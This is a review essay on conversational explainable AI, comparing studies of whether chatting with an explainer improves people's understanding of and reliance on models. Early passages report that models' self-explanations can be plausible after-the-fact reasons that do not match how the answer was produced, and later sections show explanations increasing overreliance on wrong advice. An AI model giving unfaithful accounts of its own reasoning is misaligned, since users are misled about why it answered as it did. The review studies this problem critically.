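Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, imagine a man named David who asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that it prioritized family-friendly parks because he had mentioned a child and said he liked the outdoors. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those facts influenced the recommendation or the assistant came up with a plausible reason afterwards. If he asks a follow-up question, he will only get another explanation from the same assistant.

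Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models do not know why they behave as they do, and compare them to native speakers, who can produce correct sentences but often can't state the rules of their grammar. They hope people and models can work out the reasons together by trying new inputs and seeing what happens. The results would be evidence about the model's behaviour even if its own explanation was wrong.

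An unfaithful explanation may still be useful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) cite earlier research in which models' stated reasons did not match the process behind their answers, and test whether such reasons help anyway. People saw a yes-or-no question, a language model's answer and an altered version of the question, then predicted the model's answer to the altered version. Both people and language models acting as judges did better when they also saw the model's explanation. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge model and 15 for a stronger one.

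Explanations that the model wrote after answering improved these automated judges' predictions slightly more than step-by-step reasoning that led up to the answer. An explanation written afterwards can't have helped produce the answer. It may improve predictions because it reveals what the model treats as true, which also affects its answers to similar questions. Better predictions are therefore a good reason to show people these explanations, but they don't establish that the explanations describe how the model computed its answer.

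Follow-up questions can make the problem worse if the person stops as soon as an answer sounds right, because a plausible answer may be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues make this criticism of ECHO, a 2025 tool-calling system whose designers suggested that the language model could try again until the answer was satisfactory.

### More answers, more errors

Watson's second demand was for explanations with known error rates, and people who use explanations want this too. Of the 26 practitioners in Lakkaraju and colleagues' interviews, 24 thought that a dialogue should state how accurate each explanation is. One complained of constantly worrying about relying on an incorrect explanation or ignoring a correct one. TalkToModel tests its attributions for faithfulness, but its replies in the diabetes conversation don't include the scores, so a user can't tell from them whether the most faithful of five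 explanations is still a poor one.

Watson's third demand, for dialogue, makes the second harder to meet, because each extra answer is another claim that may be wrong. Suppose a system reports its results correctly 93% of the time, about as often as SimXAI, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one misreport in a conversation of ten answers is then

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

or slightly more than half. This leaves out mistakes in choosing the function and errors in the explanation method itself. People also tend to follow up on whatever surprises them, and a surprising score is more likely than an ordinary one to be a fluke.

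Statisticians usually deal with repeated tests by requiring stronger evidence from each one. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, a system could allow a 2.5% risk for the first answer, 1.25% for the second, and halve the allowance for each later answer. By the tenth answer, the allowance would be about 0.005%. Meeting that standard could take more runs of the model than users would wait for, and 21 of the 26 practitioners wanted answers in real time.

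Some answers avoid most of this difficulty. If A asks what would happen with an income of 60,000, the system can change that entry and rerun the lender's model. If it has understood the question and reports the result correctly, the answer is exact, however many questions she has already asked. TalkToModel answered the question about raising BMI this way, but its answer about the importance of BMI relied on estimated attributions. Although that answer included a 95% confidence interval for the average rank over patients, from 2.685 to 3.035, the interval doesn't show whether the attributions themselves are right. A designer could therefore let people ask as many what-if questions as they like, and use the stricter statistical tests only for attributions and other estimates.

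## Do people understand a model better when they can ask questions?

A conversational explainer can report every result correctly and still leave its user with a wrong idea of the model, so researchers test the users as well as the software. They measure objective understanding by asking people test questions or having them predict the model's outputs, and felt understanding by asking people how well they think they understand the model. They also measure reliance, which is how often people follow the model's advice. Following wrong advice is called overreliance.

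### Looking up answers

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel, which answers typed questions, with a popular dashboard that offers similar analyses through tabs and menus. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without machine-learning training, and 13 people with graduate-level training. They answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with each system. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction.

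The healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and 74.7% with the dashboard, and marked the rest "could not determine". Of their answers, 91.8% were right with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. The trained group got 100% right with TalkToModel and 62.5% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard.

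Most participants also preferred TalkToModel. Among the healthcare workers, 82.2% found it easier and 73.3% said they would be more likely to use it in future. In the trained group, 84.6% found it easier, but only 53.8% said they would be more likely to use it.

People had the dashboard or TalkToModel open while they answered, so the experiment shows how well they could find an answer rather than whether they had learned how the model behaves. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer these with the dashboard, they had to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the features, whereas with TalkToModel they only had to type the question.

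Such scores also depend heavily on the chat software. Nguyen and colleagues had 30 lay people question a diabetes model through TalkToModel's original software and through SimXAI, which used the same explanation methods. People answered 59.0% of the test questions correctly with the original and 92.1% with SimXAI, and needed half as many turns per correct answer. This gain came from better conversation alone, but the experiment had no condition with static explanations, and here too people could still use the software during the test.

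### The same answers, read or requested

An experiment on whether people learn more by asking questions has to give those who ask and those who don't the same content, then remove it before the test. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) met both conditions. Its model used facts such as age and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first guessed the model's predictions by intuition, then saw its predictions for a series of people, with explanations. One group read all the explanations in a written report. The other chose questions from a list, such as what would change the prediction, and got the same explanations one at a time in a chat window. Finally, both groups predicted the model's output for the original cases again, without help.

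The groups did about equally well at the start, but the question group did better in the final test (p = 0.004). The paper gives no effect size, but its test statistic, U, counts how often a member of the report group outscored a member of the question group:

U / (n₁ × n₂) = 1,003 / (54 × 53) ≈ 0.35

If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who asked questions has about a 65% chance of scoring higher. This is a moderate advantage, since 50% would mean no difference. The groups did not differ in confidence or in how well they felt they understood the model, so the people who had learned more didn't notice it.

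Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. One of their checks removed people who cited "work life balance", a random attribute that did not influence the model, to justify their final predictions. Removing people for a mistake in the final test could distort the comparison if one format led to more such mistakes than the other.

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) tested something closer to the free conversation Watson had in mind. They showed 120 people the predictions of three image classifiers and asked which would be most accurate on new pictures. The classifiers agreed on every picture but for different reasons, so people could tell which was best only from the explanations. Half the participants then typed questions to what they believed was an automated system but was actually a human expert. The others read about the explanations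 for 15 minutes. Conversation improved people's choice of classifier, their sense of understanding and their trust in the explanations, while reading improved none of these. But the expert could say things that the reading material left out, so the improvements may have come from the expert's extra information rather than from the dialogue itself.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) found no measurable advantage from a chat assistant. In the experiment, 42 people predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a model that the researchers deliberately trained on too little data, so that it made noticeable mistakes. Everyone saw charts of how each feature affected the model's predictions. One group could also question a language-model assistant, and the other could consult a fixed set of questions and answers.

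In a later test without either aid, the chat group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly and the other group 47%. The chat group identified 34% of the regions where the model was unreliable, compared with 31% for the other group. The chat group's predictions were off by 100.7 rentals on average, compared with 97.9 for the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

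Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change the result. But their figures imply a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the understanding test, so a useful benefit remains possible. Participants also made only modest use of the assistant, which limited how much it could teach them.

### More explanation, more agreement

People often want to understand a model so that they can decide when to follow it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge ten loan applications. For each application, people decided alone, then saw the model's advice and could change their decision. The model was right about seven of the ten.

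One group saw no explanations. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and counterfactuals. Two groups got the same five kinds through a chat with buttons, and for one of them, the chat also compared the person's reasons with the model's. The last group could type anything to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4.

| Condition | Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | Switched from a wrong answer when the model was right | Final accuracy | Average minutes |
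|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.57 | 0.35 | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 65% | 34 |
| Button chat | 0.23 | 0.60 | 67% | 52 |
| Button chat with feedback on reasons | 0.26 | 0.52 | 64% | 45 |
| Language-model chat | 0.11 | 0.48 | 63% | 62 |

Compared with no explanations, all four kinds of explanation made people significantly more likely to give up a right answer, and the language-model chat did so significantly more than the dashboard. People also tended to accept good advice more often, but this increase was significant only for the plain button chat. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and final accuracy did not differ significantly. Every group averaged less than the 70% it would have scored by always following the model.

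Conversation did not significantly improve how well people felt they understood the model compared with the dashboard, and the language-model group did worse than the other explanation groups on the objective measure. But that measure is weak because it compared SHAP's ranking with the three features that people said had influenced their own decisions, so someone who understood the model but disagreed with it could get a low score.

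The tests found that conversation had no significant advantage over a dashboard in understanding or trust, although the abstract says it can be better for both. He and colleagues also added the language-model group later, outside their preregistered plan, and each person saw only three cases in which the model was wrong. The figure of 0.11 is therefore less reliable than the general drop from 0.57.

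He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have seen an explanation believe they understand a system more deeply than they do. People who felt they understood the features better did tend to keep fewer of their right answers (correlation −0.29). But the correlation was almost the same for objectively measured understanding (−0.30), so false confidence is unlikely to be the whole cause. Some people also asked the chatbot whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy, which meant using it as a second adviser instead of a way to check the system's advice. Lomo, Singh and Ray (2026), in *Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, suggest that dialogue may persuade people by making the system seem more human.

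Written explanations can have a similar effect without any conversation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations led people to follow correct advice more often (74.6%, against 69.9% without explanations) but not to override wrong advice more often (37.7%, against 40.0%). In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

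*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exception, on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People got 72.5% right with a language model's explanations and 48.5% with its answers alone. With the explanations, they also recovered from 47.5% of the model's mistakes, the highest rate of any condition. Explanations may have helped here because an LSAT question contains what a reader needs to check an argument, whereas a loan application doesn't reveal whether the applicant will repay.

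### Misreadings that survive further answers

People can also misunderstand the explanation itself. For *Explanation Navigator*, Yueqing Xuan, Kacper Sokol and Danula Hettiachchi interviewed nine lay people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The interviewees saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation and ICE curves, one at a time, all for a single applicant. For each explanation, they had to say which features mattered most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant could change to reach a higher score. None of the three explanations was enough to answer all four questions.

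The interviewees usually understood what an explanation showed, but when it didn't contain the answer, they rarely said so and filled the gap with assumptions. All nine ranked the features by the slope or shape of the ICE curves, although a curve shows how the prediction would change with the feature, not how much the feature's current value contributed to it. Four thought a negative SHAP score showed which way the feature should change, but a negative score for the number of loans could mean the applicant has too many or too few.

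Next, the interviewees saw all three explanations together, so they had the information to answer every question. Many kept relying on their favourite and took any agreement from the others as confirmation. The interviewees then used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation, but the misreadings often persisted. One person read about feature attribution and still preferred to take the ranking from the ICE curves. The chatbot gave people the right information but didn't tell them what was wrong with their original inferences.

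Xuan and colleagues designed the Explanation Navigator to correct this. It handles a question in four steps:

1. It works out what the person wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can support an answer, using a stored description of each method's purpose, mechanism and limits.
3. If the explanation can't, it says why.
4. It then shows an explanation that can, and says why that one is suitable.

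If someone looking at an ICE curve asked which feature matters most, the system would explain that the curve varies one feature and holds the rest fixed, so it can't rank features. The system would then show a SHAP chart.

An online experiment with 316 people tested this on feature attribution and ICE curves. One group saw only the explanation, with a short note on what it conveys. The second group used a chatbot that stopped after the third step, and the last group used the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants, without access to the chatbot. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

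| Correctly recognized what the explanation could not show | Feature attribution | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chat that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The Navigator group also did about 13 percentage points better on the four questions that the explanation could answer. If its members had simply become suspicious and chosen "cannot tell" more often, they would have done worse on those questions. They did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand. In the feature-attribution condition, people who had learned only about the limits knew more than those who had never used a chatbot but rated the chart as less detailed, which is the opposite of an illusion of depth.

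The experiment provides weaker evidence that conversation itself helps. The chat groups took about 16 minutes, compared with 10 for the explanation-only group, and had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. The extra time and effort may explain part of their advantage over that group, but not the gap between the two chat groups, which had the same requirement and took almost equally long. The Navigator's stored descriptions also included common misreadings from the interviews, and the test included questions about similar ones.

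No group received further explanations without a statement of limits, so the only evidence that further explanations alone would not have been enough comes from the nine interviews. No group received the same corrections in a printed guide either. The test measured whether people understood the explanation's limits, but not whether they could predict the model's output or reject bad advice.

### Why the results differ

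| Study | Alternative to dialogue | Same content? | How people asked | Help open during test? | Objective result of dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | Dashboard | Similar | Free typing | Yes | Better |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reading material | No | Free typing to a human expert | No | Better |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Full written report | Yes | Questions from a list | No | Better |
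| He and colleagues | Dashboard | Same five methods | Buttons or free typing, with at least two explanations per case | Yes | No clear difference with buttons, worse with a language model |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Fixed questions and answers | Similar topics | Free typing, optional | No | No clear difference |
| *Explanation Navigator* | Explanation with a short note | No | Free typing, at least five questions per applicant | No | Better |

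Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compared dialogue with. Dialogue improved understanding in the study by Mindlin and colleagues, where the alternative was a report that showed everything at once. It did not improve understanding over the dashboard used by He and colleagues, which already let people choose which explanation to see, or over the fixed answers used by Kruschel and colleagues, which let people look up a topic. The benefit may therefore come from choosing what to see next, which doesn't require a chatbot.

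Two studies of interactive displays only partly fit this interpretation. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), 125 people checked a language model's solutions to maths problems. Those who read plain text detected 73.5% of the errors, while those who used interactive displays of the same reasoning detected 80.6% to 85.6%. The displays also added colours and summaries, which may account for some of the gain.

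In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) had 24 people try interactive explanations of a model that identifies birds. Participants liked labels that appeared when they pointed at part of a picture, but half found it overwhelming to edit the bird and watch the explanation change. They did not rate their understanding of the model higher with the interactive versions.

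Conversation appears to help more when the explainer says something that the static version left out, as Zhang and colleagues' human expert could and the Explanation Navigator does. Requiring people to ask questions may also make a system look more useful than it would be in practice, because people often ignore help when they can. But requiring people to look at explanations isn't enough to prevent overreliance, which He and colleagues still found when they required at least two explanations per case.

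### Does interaction promote trust?

Watson expected people to trust explanations more if they could question them. Zhang et al. found that trust increased after a conversation with an expert. He et al. found no significant difference in trust between a dashboard and a chat interface, and their participants were worse at resisting the model's errors when they had explanations. The language-model group could ask anything and asked 1,946 questions, but kept the fewest right answers.

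Seeing whether a model's advice was correct may help people more than asking questions about it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people adjusted their reliance on a language model to its actual reliability when they received the correct answers as feedback. This held whether the model gave fixed hints or open-ended advice. Even with feedback, an unhelpful model persuaded people 61% of the time when they had not been confident in their own answer.

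Feedback may also help explain why both groups in Kruschel and colleagues' study predicted bike rentals more accurately than the faulty model. Participants had practised on 16 cases with feedback on the model's accuracy and their own, and they knew from the start that the model was imperfect. Jack, the patient in Watson's example, can't get such feedback on his own diagnosis before he must decide on treatment. He could learn how often the model had been right about similar patients, but with a rare disease there may be very few.
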